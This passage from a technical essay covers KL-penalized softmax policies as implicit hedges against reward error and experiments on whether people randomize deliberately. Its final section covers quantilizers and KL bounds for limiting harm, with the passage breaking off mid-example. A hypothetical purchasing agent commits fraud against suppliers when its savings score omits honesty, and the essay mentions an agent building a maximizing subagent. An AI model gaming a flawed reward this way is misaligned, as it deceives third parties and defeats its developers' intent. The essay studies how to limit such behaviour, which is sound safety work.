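The limit on the adversary stops it from lowering every reward at once, because each exponential would then exceed 1 and so would their average. The adversary can't even lower the average reward under the base policy, so the even split in the example guarantees exactly what it earns when the estimates are right.

Suppose the agent overestimated both rewards by 0.1, and they are really 1.0 and 0.7. The softmax policy at $\beta = 1$ then earns 0.872, well below its guarantee of 0.961. Now suppose instead that the agent was right about B, but A is really worth 0.5. The softmax policy then earns 0.628, while always taking B would have earned 0.8. Both cases lie outside the robust set. The set excludes every case in which the agent overestimated one reward and got all the others exactly right, because the adversary has to offset each cut by raising another reward.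 To lower A's reward by 0.6, it must raise B's by at least 1.73.

There is also a ceiling on how far a single reward can fall:

$$\Delta(a) < \frac1\beta\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this ceiling, but only by raising the other rewards without limit. At $\beta = 1$, the ceiling is 0.01 for an action the base policy takes 99% of the time, 0.693 for one it takes half the time, and 4.6 for one it takes 1% of the time. An agent with a KL penalty thus behaves as if it trusted its estimates for common actions and distrusted them for rare ones. This is sensible if the estimates come from observing the base policy, which provides more data on common actions. If the estimates for common actions are also wrong, the set gives little protection.

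### Decisions over time

Brekelmans and colleagues extend the argument to Markov decision processes. Write $Q(a,s)$ for the reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ plus the discounted value of the state that follows, with future penalties already deducted. The softmax formula then holds in each state with $Q$ in place of the reward, and the adversary's best reply is

$$\Delta(a,s) = \frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)} = Q(a,s) - V(s),$$

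where $V(s)$ is the value of the state. Reinforcement learning researchers call the right-hand side the advantage of the action. After the adversary's changes every action in a state is worth $V(s)$, so the indifference condition carries over. The guarantee does too: for any modified reward function in the robust set, the agent's expected total reward is at least the value of the penalized objective.

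Suppose A gives an immediate reward of 0.1 and leads to a second decision, between the rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 from the earlier example. B gives 0.8 and ends the problem. With $\beta = 1$, even base policies and no discounting, the second decision is worth 0.961, so A is worth 1.061. The agent chooses A 56.5% of the time, and its guarantee for the whole problem is 0.939.

The limit on the adversary applies to each state separately and, within a state, ties the actions together, as in an s-rectangular set.

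To show what the adversary does, Brekelmans and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world, where it earned 5 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping into water. In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right, towards the goal, and raises the reward for moving up or down, towards the water. When the penalty is weak, the adversary can change the rewards only slightly, and the agent's policy is nearly deterministic. Indifference, where all the actions in a square have the same modified value, holds only if the agent has learned the optimal policy for its objective, so comparing these values is also a way to check the training.

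They suggest that an agent could use such a penalty to express uncertainty about its reward function, for instance when it has learned the rewards from human preferences.

### Uncertain tastes

Economists reached a similar result from the study of human choice. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2013), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, start from a person who chooses probabilities $p(x)$ for the items on a menu so as to maximize

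$$\sum_x \left[u(x)\,p(x) - c(p(x))\right],$$

where $c$ is a convex cost. If $c(p) = \frac1\beta\,p\log p$, the result is the softmax policy with equal base weights. Other cost functions lead to other patterns of random choice.

Their Proposition 7 states that a person makes choices of this kind if and only if the same choices solve

$$\max_p\,\min_\varepsilon\left\{\sum_x p(x)\,[u(x)+\varepsilon_x] + \sum_x \phi(\varepsilon_x)\right\}$$

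for a suitable convex function $\phi$. Think of a diner who knows roughly how much they like each dish but not how much they will like it today. The unknown part is $\varepsilon_x$, and the diner imagines that Nature picks it to spoil the meal, at a price $\phi$. This is a form of variational preferences, with the uncertainty now about the diner's own tastes instead of an urn. As in the earlier derivation, $c$ and $\phi$ are convex duals of each other.

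For the softmax policy, $\phi(\varepsilon) = \frac1\beta\,e^{-\beta\varepsilon}$, and Nature chooses $\varepsilon_x = -\frac1\beta\log p(x)$. If the two dishes have utilities of 1.1 and 0.8 and $\beta = 1$, the diner orders the better one 57.4% of the time. Nature adds 0.554 to its utility and 0.854 to that of the other dish, which brings both to 1.654. Fudenberg and colleagues compare the larger addition to the dish ordered less often to fear of regret, since the diner worries that the dish they passed over would have been very good.

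The same paper also offers a rival explanation, in which paying attention or carrying out a choice carefully takes effort. Because Proposition 7 holds in both directions, data on how often people choose each item can reject both explanations together but can't favour one over the other. Under the softmax policy, for example, the ratio between the probabilities of two dishes must be the same on every menu that offers both. A diner whose ratios change from menu to menu is not following that policy, whether out of caution or to save effort.

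### A dispute over where to draw the set

Nature can only improve the dishes because the entropy cost has no base policy in it. The same feature has caused a disagreement about AI training. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, study agents that receive a bonus for entropy, and derive a robust set from the bonus alone. In the form in which Brekelmans and colleagues restate it, the limit on the adversary is

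$$\sum_a e^{\beta\Delta(a)} \le 1.$$

With two or more actions, every $\Delta(a)$ must now be negative, so the adversary can only raise rewards, and the set excludes the rewards the agent trained on. In the example with A and B, the guarantee becomes 1.654, but the agent earns only 0.972 if the original rewards are correct. Eysenbach and Levine write that the method is not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Eysenbach and Levine also argue in an appendix that a stronger entropy bonus can make a policy less robust to changes in the reward. But they recommend a larger bonus for robustness to changes in how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

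Brekelmans and colleagues restore the base policy. An entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty towards a uniform base policy only by a constant, $\frac1\beta\log n$ for $n$ actions. Subtracting this constant moves the whole set down, by 0.693 in the example at $\beta = 1$ and by 0.069 at $\beta = 10$. The set then includes the original rewards and grows as the penalty gets stronger, as one would expect.

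Their version is more useful, since a guarantee that doesn't cover the agent's own estimates is of little use against errors in them. But the constant doesn't affect what the agent does. Two research groups can therefore study the same agent, with the same probabilities, and disagree about which errors it guards against without either making an algebra mistake. Brekelmans and colleagues also mention a third set, from Esther Derman and colleagues, that is smaller and has a different shape but leads to the same worst case.

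### Does the agent really hedge?

The duality can be read to mean that any agent with a softmax policy is protecting itself. Brekelmans and colleagues write that a regularized agent "implicitly hedges", and Ortega and Lee suggest that agents that randomize express their information limits by guarding against bad outcomes.

The proof of the guarantee uses only the policy, the base policy, the rewards and $\beta$, so the guarantee doesn't depend on why the agent randomizes. Suppose a vending machine has a loose spring that makes it dispense coffee 57.4% of the time and tea 42.6% of the time, whichever button you press. If you value coffee at 1.1 and tea at 0.8, you can expect at least 0.961 per cup for every reward function in the robust set. This protection is as good as the softmax agent's, even though the machine's randomness comes from a mechanical fault and has nothing to do with your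 tastes.

One can supply such an adversary for almost any stochastic policy after the fact. Pick a base policy and a value of $\beta$, and define the rewards as

$$r(a) = \frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \text{constant}.$$

The policy is then the softmax policy for these rewards, and it has a robust set. The exceptions are policies that never take some action the base policy takes, because the adversary could raise that action's reward without limit and would have no best reply. Ortega and Lee make the general point that one can always engineer an objective that a given policy optimizes.

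The probabilities alone don't determine the size of the set either. With an even base policy, a 57.4% chance of taking A fits a reward advantage of 0.3 at $\beta = 1$, 0.03 at $\beta = 10$, or 3 at $\beta = 0.1$. The largest possible cuts are 0.693, 0.069 and 6.93 respectively, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell whether the agent is guarding against small errors or errors a hundred times larger.

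Other stories fit the same numbers without any adversary. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, consider an agent that has to find a hidden goal and must use the same policy on every attempt. Suppose that a cookie is in jar A with a probability of 64.6% and in jar B with a probability of 35.4%, and that the agent keeps drawing a jar at random until it finds the cookie. The expected number of attempts is

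$$\sum_a \frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)},$$

where $p(a)$ is the chance that the cookie is in jar $a$. This is lowest when $\pi(a)$ is proportional to the square root of $p(a)$, which means looking in jar A 57.4% of the time. The agent then needs 1.96 attempts on average, compared with 2 for an even split, while always looking in jar A may never succeed. Eysenbach and Levine concede that their general proof doesn't say where a suitable reward function would come from. It shows that an entropy-regularized policy is the best one for *some* hidden-goal problem, which need not be a problem that anyone has.

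Rational inattention is another such explanation. The mechanic fears no tampering and spends the 0.164 on tests, whereas in the adversarial version the adversary can take away the same 0.164. If nobody tampers with the payoffs, the agent in the adversarial version keeps the full average payoff of 0.881, but the mechanic has still spent the 0.164.

The adversarial reading can also be misleading. When part 1 is at fault 90% of the time, the mechanic runs no tests and always replaces part 1, so always replacing part 1 is also the base policy. The adversary can then cut the payoff for replacing part 1 by at most $\frac1\beta\log 1 = 0$. Under this reading the mechanic is completely protected from the adversary, even though the repair is wrong every time part 2 is at fault.

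Conversely, an agent can guard against an adversary without randomizing. Brekelmans and colleagues also study α-divergences, a family of penalties that includes the KL penalty. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 10$, an agent with rewards of 1.1 for A and 0.8 for B and an even base policy always takes A. The adversary lowers A's reward to 1.05 and raises B's to 0.95, so A is still better and the indifference condition fails. The agent is still guaranteed a reward of 1.05, even though its policy has zero entropy.

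A developer can use the duality to work out which reward errors a policy would be protected against, but has to measure separately whether the reward function contains those errors. If human raters like some common kind of answer much less than the reward model predicted, and like everything else about as much as predicted, the true rewards lie outside the robust set for every value of $\beta$. If the predictions are wrong mainly for answers that the base policy rarely gives, and the errors roughly cancel out, the robust set for a suitable $\beta$ may contain the true rewards, even if the developer chose that $\beta$ for another reason, such as keeping training stable.

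## What experiments on people show about deliberate and accidental randomness

Experimenters can't tell from how often a person picks each option whether the person was hedging or saving effort, so they have varied the circumstances of the choice. They tell people that a question is being repeated, offer a coin flip as an option, explain what the coin flip does, or pay more for a right answer.

### The same question three times in a row

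People who face the same choice twice often answer differently. In older experiments, the repetitions were far apart and unannounced, so a change of mood or a lapse of memory could explain the different answers. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) added a part in which the subjects knew about the repetitions.

The 80 subjects, undergraduates in Los Angeles, chose between pairs of lotteries with four equally likely payoffs, in tokens worth five cents each. In one "hard" pair, the first lottery paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and the second paid 16, 16, 94 or 94. In other pairs, one lottery was clearly better. In the first part of the experiment, questions were repeated with other questions in between. Later, the subjects answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing in advance that each would be repeated. Only one randomly chosen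 round counted for payment, so varying their answers did not spread the risk as a portfolio of investments would.

When the repetitions were scattered, 90% of the subjects gave different answers to the same question at least once. When the repetitions came in a row, 71% did. Nearly all of the variation was in the hard pairs, and closeness in expected payoff doesn't explain it. Just 6% of subjects varied their answers on a pair whose expected payoffs differed by only half a token, but where one lottery was never worse than the other. At least 39% varied their answers on the hard pair above, where the difference was 7.25 tokens.

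A rationally inattentive agent shouldn't change its answer when the same question is asked three times in a row. A mechanic who has one test result strictly prefers one repair and would choose it all three times. Agranov and Ortoleva found that 61% of their subjects varied their answers both when the repetitions were consecutive and when they were scattered, but never when one lottery was plainly better, which suggests that they were randomizing deliberately. Another 23% varied their answers only when the repetitions were scattered, as people with shifting tastes or occasional errors would, and 6% never did. In a questionnaire, 79% of those who had varied their consecutive answers said they did so on purpose. Subjects also spent a long time on the first of three repetitions and almost none on the other two, as if carrying out a plan.

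This classification assumes that a person's tastes stay the same over three consecutive questions. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that someone whose tastes changed between them would look like a deliberate randomizer. The coin-flip evidence is less open to this objection. For one repetition of each question, subjects could pay a token to have a computer flip a coin between the two lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. A person who just follows the taste of the moment would never pay for that, although a person who makes mistakes might.

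One explanation for deliberate randomizing is that people are unsure of their own taste for risk. In this model, a person works out what each lottery is worth in cash under several utility functions and goes by the lowest figure. If one lottery looks poor under some of these functions and the other looks poor under different ones, a mixture of the two can be acceptable under all of them.

### Coins, rankings and ranges

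Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker asked people to choose twice from the same options and then drew lots to decide which choice would count. According to a later overview by Agranov and Ortoleva, 28% chose differently the second time, and 53% let a free coin flip decide when they could. Dwenger and colleagues also studied a German clearinghouse for university admissions, which required applicants to submit several rankings of universities at once and used one of them at random. Although they had no strategic reason to, 14% of these applicants submitted rankings that contradicted each other, in effect drawing lots over where to study. Dwenger and colleagues suggest that people choose randomly to avoid responsibility for a decision, a different motive from hedging.

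Other experiments let people set the probabilities themselves. In one by Agranov and Ortoleva, subjects chose between a sure amount and an even chance of $20 or nothing. The average subject wanted to randomize for every sure amount from $5.30 to $12. The model of uncertain tastes can't explain a range this wide. Under every utility function, including the one that gives the lottery its lowest cash value, a mixture of the sure amount and the lottery is worth something between the two, so the mixture never beats the better option. As with the bets on the urn, a sure payment doesn't help as part of a hedge.

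Randomizing also seems to be partly a habit. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had people answer the same question 20 times in several kinds of task, and found that those who varied their answers in one kind of task tended to do so in the others. They did this even when it only lowered their chance of winning, though less often when they made the 20 choices one by one. The wording also matters. When Permana offered a random draw under the label "I am not sure what to choose", people chose it less than 10% of the time.

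### Do ambiguity-averse people want the coin?

The subjects in the experiment with repeated questions knew all of the odds. In *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, Dominiak and Schnedler (2009) tested whether people who dislike unknown odds also like to randomize. They asked 88 subjects to value bets on an urn with known proportions of white and yellow balls, bets on an urn with unknown proportions, and a "chameleon ticket", for which a coin flip decided the colour of the bet on the unknown urn. They paid for every decision, because paying for one at random would have added more randomness.

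| | Ambiguity-averse | Neutral | Ambiguity-loving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valued the chameleon ticket above both colours | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Valued it no higher than the better colour and no lower than the worse | 24 | 23 | 6 |
| Valued it below both colours | 14 | 5 | 2 |

Only 10 of the 48 ambiguity-averse subjects liked mixing in the way Schmeidler's axiom describes, and more of the 48 disliked the coin than liked it. The axiom applies most directly to the 35 who valued the two colours equally. Of these, 6 liked the coin, 17 were neutral and 12 disliked it. Saito described these 35 as people who like late randomization, but the experiment measured their ambiguity aversion. Dominiak and Schnedler suggest that people may dislike complexity or the loss of control. A winning ticket paid only ten cents. The description of the chameleon ticket, in which the coin determines which ticket the subject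 receives, may also have encouraged people to read the bet by rows.

Oechssler and Roomets (2019), in *Savage vs. Anscombe-Aumann*, drew a ball before tossing a coin, and told their 124 subjects so. Each subject chose one of six bets. Two were on the coin alone and paid $20, two were on the ball's colour, and two were hedges that combined the coin and the colour. The hedges paid $22 in one version and $21 in the other. Anyone who accepts Raiffa's argument should prefer a hedge to a coin bet, since both have an even chance of winning and the hedge pays more. Yet 34.7% of subjects chose a coin bet and 33.9% chose a hedge.

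People who picked blindly would also have chosen each type of bet a third of the time, but subjects' choices were related to their questionnaire answers. Subjects who gave ambiguity-averse answers to a hypothetical question about a three-coloured urn were more likely to bet on the coin, but no more likely to choose a hedge. Subjects who chose a hedge tended to mention the size of the prizes. When the hedges paid $22, the highest prize on offer, 37.6% chose one, compared with 22.6% when the hedges paid $21 and the colour bets paid $22. Many of them therefore seem to have chosen a hedge more for the prize than for the protection.

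Cettolin and Riedl offered participants a risky option, an ambiguous option and an even gamble between the two, and about half took the gamble. For a maxmin agent this gamble isn't a hedge, because the risky option, like a sure payment, is worth the same whatever the unknown urn contains. Many who took it may have been unable to rank the two options. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, reports that about 16% of the participants behaved in a way that fits both incomplete preferences and a preference for randomizing.

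*Hedging Against Ambiguity?* (2023) finds that more ambiguity-averse participants were more likely to mix. However, they mixed no more when there was more ambiguity, and changing the relationship between the options made no difference. Mixing only works as a hedge if the options do badly in different states. People who mix just as readily when the options do badly together may want protection, but they aren't checking whether the mixture provides it.

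### Hedging through the payment rule

Experimenters often ask several questions and pay for one chosen at random. This random payment can give an ambiguity-averse subject the equivalent of Raiffa's coin. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested whether people use it.

One bag held a red chip and a blue chip, and another held two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid €10 with the known bag and €10.20 with the unknown one. Some subjects picked a colour and then chose a bag, and 50% of them gave up the extra 20 cents to bet on the known bag. Other subjects chose one bag for a bet on red and one for a bet on blue, and a die roll decided which bet counted. Choosing the unknown bag for both bets then gives an even chance of €10.20 whatever the bag contains. Only 28.7% of these subjects chose the known bag for both bets when the experimenters rolled the die before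 the choices, and 25.3% when the experimenters rolled it after drawing the chips. These two figures do not differ significantly, so the timing of the roll seems to have mattered little.

If subjects had chosen bags blindly, the share would also have fallen from 50% to 25%, but all four combinations of answers would have been about equally common. Instead, 72 of the 174 subjects chose the unknown bag twice, and only 15 chose it for red but not for blue. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated the two questions as one problem and hedged. That is between a fifth and a quarter of all subjects. This result is probably the best evidence that people hedge against ambiguity at all.

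The experimenters' die gave these subjects their hedge, so their own choices didn't have to be random. A follow-up experiment with 215 people tested whether people hedged by flipping a mental coin. In one version, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after the subjects had sealed their choices. In some models of ambiguity aversion, such as Saito's, this makes a mental coin flip useless, so subjects who relied on one should have switched to the known bag. The choices hardly changed. The effect of the payment rule was also weaker in the follow-up, at 11 percentage points, and could be due to chance.

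### What an explanation changes

People who don't choose a hedge may not want one, or may not recognize it as one. The videos in the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues help to separate these possibilities. Subjects could bet on white, which had a known 49% chance, or on green or yellow, and some could also choose the binding coin flip.

| Videos watched before choosing | Bet on white when there was no coin option | Bet on white when there was a coin option | Chose the coin |
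|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| The coin flip by columns (it wins half the time for either ball) | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| The coin flip by rows (unknown odds after heads or tails) | not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

The videos contained no new facts about the payoffs, so watching them should not have changed the choices of people who fully understood the bets. Instead, the share who chose the coin rose from 26% to 67% after the video that explained Raiffa's argument. Some subjects may have taken this video as a hint from the experimenters, but 55% still chose the coin after watching the arguments for both readings. Even after the video that argued against the coin, 41% chose it, although with only 44 subjects in this group the rise from 26% could be due to chance. Just spending a few minutes thinking about the coin may have made it more attractive.

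The 26% is therefore a poor measure of how many people want a hedge, because it also depends on how many had worked out what the coin does. Kuzmics and colleagues use the choices made after both videos, which are a better guide to preferences, to sort their subjects roughly into three groups. At least 23% bet on white even when the coin was available, which no standard model of ambiguity aversion allows. Up to 35% made choices that fit ambiguity aversion but not expected utility, and the rest could have been maximizing expected utility. However, 17% of the subjects without a coin option, compared with 3% of those with one, said that the videos had made their preferences less clear, so some of them may have had no settled preference.

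### Paying for accuracy

Costly attention is easier to test, because the experimenter can set a task that has a right answer. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2017) showed people a screen of red and blue balls and had them choose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many balls were red. People made errors even though there was no time limit and they could have counted the balls and always been right.

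In one experiment, Dean and Neligh varied the reward for a right answer. Overall, accuracy responded to the reward as the general theory of rational inattention predicts, and 81% of subjects showed no significant violation of that theory. The test is easy to pass because the theory allows any cost of information.

The entropy-based cost behind the softmax formula fit the results less well. Under that formula, doubling the reward squares the odds of a right answer, just as halving the price of information did for the mechanic. Subjects typically improved less than that. So if we estimate a person's inverse temperature at one level of stakes, we will tend to overestimate their accuracy at higher stakes.

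Another experiment reproduced an effect that Matějka and McKay had predicted, in which adding an option makes an existing one more popular. Neither random tastes nor a fixed amount of noise in what people see can produce this effect, so it is strong evidence that people adjust how much they learn according to what the information is worth.

Dean and Neligh also tested whether all states are equally easy to tell apart, as the entropy-based cost implies. Under that cost, distinguishing 49 red balls from 51 should take no more effort than distinguishing 10 from 90, as long as the payoffs are the same. The states were not equally easy to tell apart in the task with balls, but the formula was a reasonable approximation when the task was to recognize letters, which don't form a scale as numbers of balls do.

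### Noise or strategy?

Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with 109 students in Rome and a new set of lotteries. When repetitions were scattered, the rate of switching was 34.3% for easy pairs and 38.4% for hard ones. When they were consecutive, it fell to 20.4% and 27.1%. They attribute the difference to lapses of attention and memory, and regard the remaining switching, about 60% of the total for easy pairs and 70% for hard ones, as deliberate. But in their regressions, which control for other features of each choice, switching was no less likely when the repetitions were consecutive and, if anything, slightly more likely.

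Neither the difficulty label nor the time people took predicted switching, and Manghi and colleagues conclude that cognitive load doesn't explain it. This is a weak test of costly attention, because they didn't vary cognitive load directly and their easy pairs were not very easy. One was a choice between a 37.5% chance of 10 and a 12.5% chance of 30, which have the same expected value.

A conflict between the lotteries' most striking features did predict switching, such as when the lottery with the better chance of the top prize also had a higher chance of paying nothing. In such pairs, a choice of the lottery with the better chance of the top prize was especially likely to be a switch. Manghi and colleagues think people deliberately try for the big prize now and then. Part of this pattern may arise because they measured switching as a departure from the person's first answer. If most people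 start with the safer lottery, most departures will be towards the riskier one.

Adeney asked more directly whether people who create a mixture want it. In the first part of the experiment, 900 online participants could mix pairs of lotteries with known odds. In the second part, they chose between their mixture and one of the original lotteries, and could mix again. Suppose someone mixed 70% of lottery A with 30% of lottery B, and was then offered A and this mixture. If they preferred the mixture to every other option, they should put all the weight on it. If they preferred A but chose with some noise, they should put more than half the weight on A.

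| How participants mixed | Fits a strict taste for the mixture | Fits a noisy preference |
|---|---|---|
| With a slider | 14.8% | 75.7% |
| With a slider, knowing that their mixtures would come back | 23.7% | 75.7% |
| By choosing ten times | 11.4% | 78.4% |
| Expected if people set the weights at random | 18.2% | 60% to 69% |

Some answers fit both explanations, so a row can add up to more than 100%. The low figures in the first column are strong evidence that most people who mix known risks don't especially value the mixture. The rise to 23.7% suggests that some participants hadn't recognized their own mixtures when they saw them again. The figures in the second column are weaker evidence than they look, because random weights would produce most of them. They also aren't evidence for costly attention in particular. Adeney notes that the experiment doesn't test models of bounded rationality,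 including those in which people gather evidence until they are ready to decide.

These results can be reconciled with Agranov and Ortoleva's questionnaire, in which most of the people who had varied their answers said they had meant to. A person can vary their answers on purpose without valuing the mixture. Someone who can't decide between two lotteries might deliberately give each a turn, but would have no reason to choose the resulting mixture over the lottery they lean towards.

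### How much each mechanism explains

Deliberate randomizing under known risks isn't evidence of ambiguity hedging, because there is no ambiguity to hedge against. With known odds, the maxmin rule is the same as expected utility, which gives no reason to mix. The 71% who varied their answers and the 29% who paid for a coin flip must have had some other reason, such as doubt about their own tastes or a wish not to decide. These people might also hedge when the odds are unknown, but that has to be tested separately. Two of the three experiments that compared ambiguity aversion with a choice to mix found no clear link.

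No experiment measures how much of a person's randomness is deliberate and how much is accidental, so any estimate is rough. In Dominiak and Schnedler's experiment, 11% of all subjects were ambiguity-averse and liked the coin. In the main experiment by Baillon and colleagues, 21% to 25% hedged through the payment rule. Perhaps a tenth to a quarter of people hedge against ambiguity when someone else supplies the randomness, and more than half may choose to once they have heard the argument for it. There is little sign that people hedge this way unprompted, so ambiguity hedging probably explains only a small part of the randomness in everyday choices.

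Costly attention explains much more of the variation in people's choices when there is a right answer that takes effort to find than when they choose between simple lotteries. Even when there is a right answer, people respond to incentives less sharply than the softmax formula predicts. With simple lotteries, people change their answers within seconds and often say that they meant to. Most of that variation probably comes from noisy or unsettled preferences, which neither costly attention nor hedging against ambiguity explains well.

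## What a spread-out AI policy protects against

People rarely hedge unprompted, but a developer can build a hedge into an AI system. Suppose a company trains an agent to buy its supplies and scores each purchase by the money it saves. The score leaves out much, including whether the agent lied to the supplier, so an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will commit fraud whenever fraud saves the most. A soft-optimizing policy favours high-scoring actions without putting all its probability on the highest. This is meant to make the agent seldom take actions whose scores are badly wrong. Whether it works depends on where the policy puts the rest of its probability.

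### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a soft-optimizing policy with a simple guarantee and presented it in 2016. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, a quantilizer starts from a base policy, for example the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping the base policy's proportions:

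$$\pi_q(a) = \begin{cases}\pi_0(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(When several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.)

Let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which is zero or more. No action's probability rises by more than a factor of $1/q$, so

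$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a).$$

If the base policy's expected harm is 0.001 and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. The developer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful, only that the base policy does little harm on average. Harm has to be measured so that it is never negative, because otherwise beneficial actions could offset a disastrous one in the base policy's average.

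Suppose the purchasing agent's base policy imitates experienced human buyers. Once in a million purchases, these buyers get the lowest price through a fraud that does 1,000 units of harm. In just under 1% of purchases they bargain hard, which harms nobody, and otherwise they pay the list price. Their expected harm is 0.001 units per purchase. The top 1% of purchases by savings consists of the fraud and the hard bargaining, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ commits fraud once in 10,000 purchases and bargains hard in the rest. Its expected harm is 0.1 units per purchase, which is exactly the limit.

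A derandomized version of this policy would always take one fixed action from the same top 1%. Its expected harm would be at most the base policy's expected harm divided by the base probability of that action. This limit is 0.001 divided by one millionth, or 1,000, if the action is the fraud, but still about 0.1 if it is hard bargaining. A fixed choice can therefore be as safe as a random one when the chosen action is common under the base policy. But when an action is a whole page of text, every particular page is extremely rare, so no fixed choice has a useful limit.

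The quantilizer is a hedge in the sense of the maxmin rule. It protects against an adversary that assigns harm to actions after seeing the policy's probabilities, but must keep the base policy's expected harm at 0.001. If the policy takes any action more than 100 times as often as the base policy does, the adversary can put all of the harm on that action and push the policy's expected harm above 0.1. A policy that guarantees expected harm of at most 0.1 must therefore keep every action within this cap. The quantilizer does so by filling the highest-scoring actions up to their caps until the probabilities add up to 1. MIRI reports that Taylor proved this is the best such policy.

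*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. You can trust the heap without trusting any particular apple. The paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, and the bound does not settle this. If the human buyers committed fraud in one purchase in a hundred, the quantilizer might commit fraud in every purchase.

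MIRI mentions a subtler worry, that an agent that only needs a good enough result might get it by building a second agent that maximizes. A quantilizer will seldom do this if the base policy almost never does. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions under the base policy tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

The cap limits successes as well as harms. If human mathematicians would find a certain proof once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ finds it at most once in 10,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly doubts that weaker optimization will add enough safety to justify the lost capability, since it restricts all of an agent's planning and not just the dangerous part. *When to use quantilization* recommends quantilizing when some actions are fairly common under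 the base policy and also much better than that policy's average, and otherwise favours plain imitation. By this criterion, quantilizing suits hard bargaining but not the search for a rare proof.

### The weaker bound from a KL penalty

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty. Unlike the quantilizer, the resulting softmax policy has no fixed cap on how much more likely an action can become. If the reward for fraud exceeds the reward for everything else by $10/\beta$, the softmax policy commits fraud in 2.2% of purchases, and this rises to 99.8% if the difference is $20/\beta$.

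The size of the KL divergence does set some limit. If an event has probability $\varepsilon$ under the base policy and $p$ under the new one, the event alone contributes enough to the divergence that

$$p \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \log 2}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The quantilizer multiplies every probability it keeps by 100, so its KL divergence is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Another policy with the same divergence can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 38%, but the quantilizer can raise it only to 0.01%. Making the event a million times rarer only halves the limit set by the KL divergence, because $\varepsilon$ appears inside a logarithm.

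For expected harm, the concavity argument that limits the reward adversary also gives, for any $t > 0$,

$$E_\pi[c] \;\le\; \frac1t\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \log\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{t c(a)}\right].$$

This bound is useful only if the sum on the right is small for some suitable $t$. The exponential grows so quickly that the sum is small only if very harmful actions are extremely rare under the base policy. A distribution has thin (or light) tails if extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast, and heavy tails if they don't. With heavy tails and no ceiling on harm, the sum is infinite for every $t$, so there is no bound.

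The next table compares the worst that a policy can do in two cases. In both, the base policy's expected harm is 0.001.

| Harm under the base policy | Any policy with a KL divergence of 4.6 | Quantilizer with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially distributed | 0.0076 | 0.0056 |
| All from a one-in-a-million action that does 1,000 units | 381 | 0.1 |

When the tails are thin, the two methods protect about equally well. In the second row, harm is capped, so the KL bound is finite, but it is thousands of times higher than the quantilizer's.

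The same inequality applies to reward error, with $c(a)$ now the amount by which the reward model overrates action $a$. If these errors have thin tails under the base policy, a small KL divergence keeps the average error small, so most of the measured reward is real.

A developer can get a cap like the quantilizer's by limiting the range of the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the softmax policy raises no action's probability by more than a factor of $e^\beta$, which is about 100 at $\beta = 4.6$. The limit on harm is then the same as for a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$, whatever the tails look like.

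Some other measures of closeness do worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. With a total variation budget of 5%, an agent can move 5% of its probability to the highest-scoring action even if the base policy never takes it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under such a limit the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward. If high reward is a sign of trouble, these are the wrong actions to favour. A limit on KL divergence at least keeps an action's probability at zero when the base policy never takes it.

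### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes how heavy-tailed rewards affect training with a KL penalty. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) The paper writes the training reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. Its first theorem is that if the reward has heavy tails under the base policy, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL divergence from the base below the limit.

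The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of a reward above a high threshold $t$ to $k/t$, for some constant $k$. Each of these rewards is at least $t$, so together they add at least about $k$ to the average. The KL divergence is roughly $k/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. With heavy tails, that logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ increases.

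For example, let the chance of a reward above $x$ be $x^{-3}$ under the base policy, for $x$ of 1 or more. The base policy's average reward is 1.5. With $k = 10$, the construction gives

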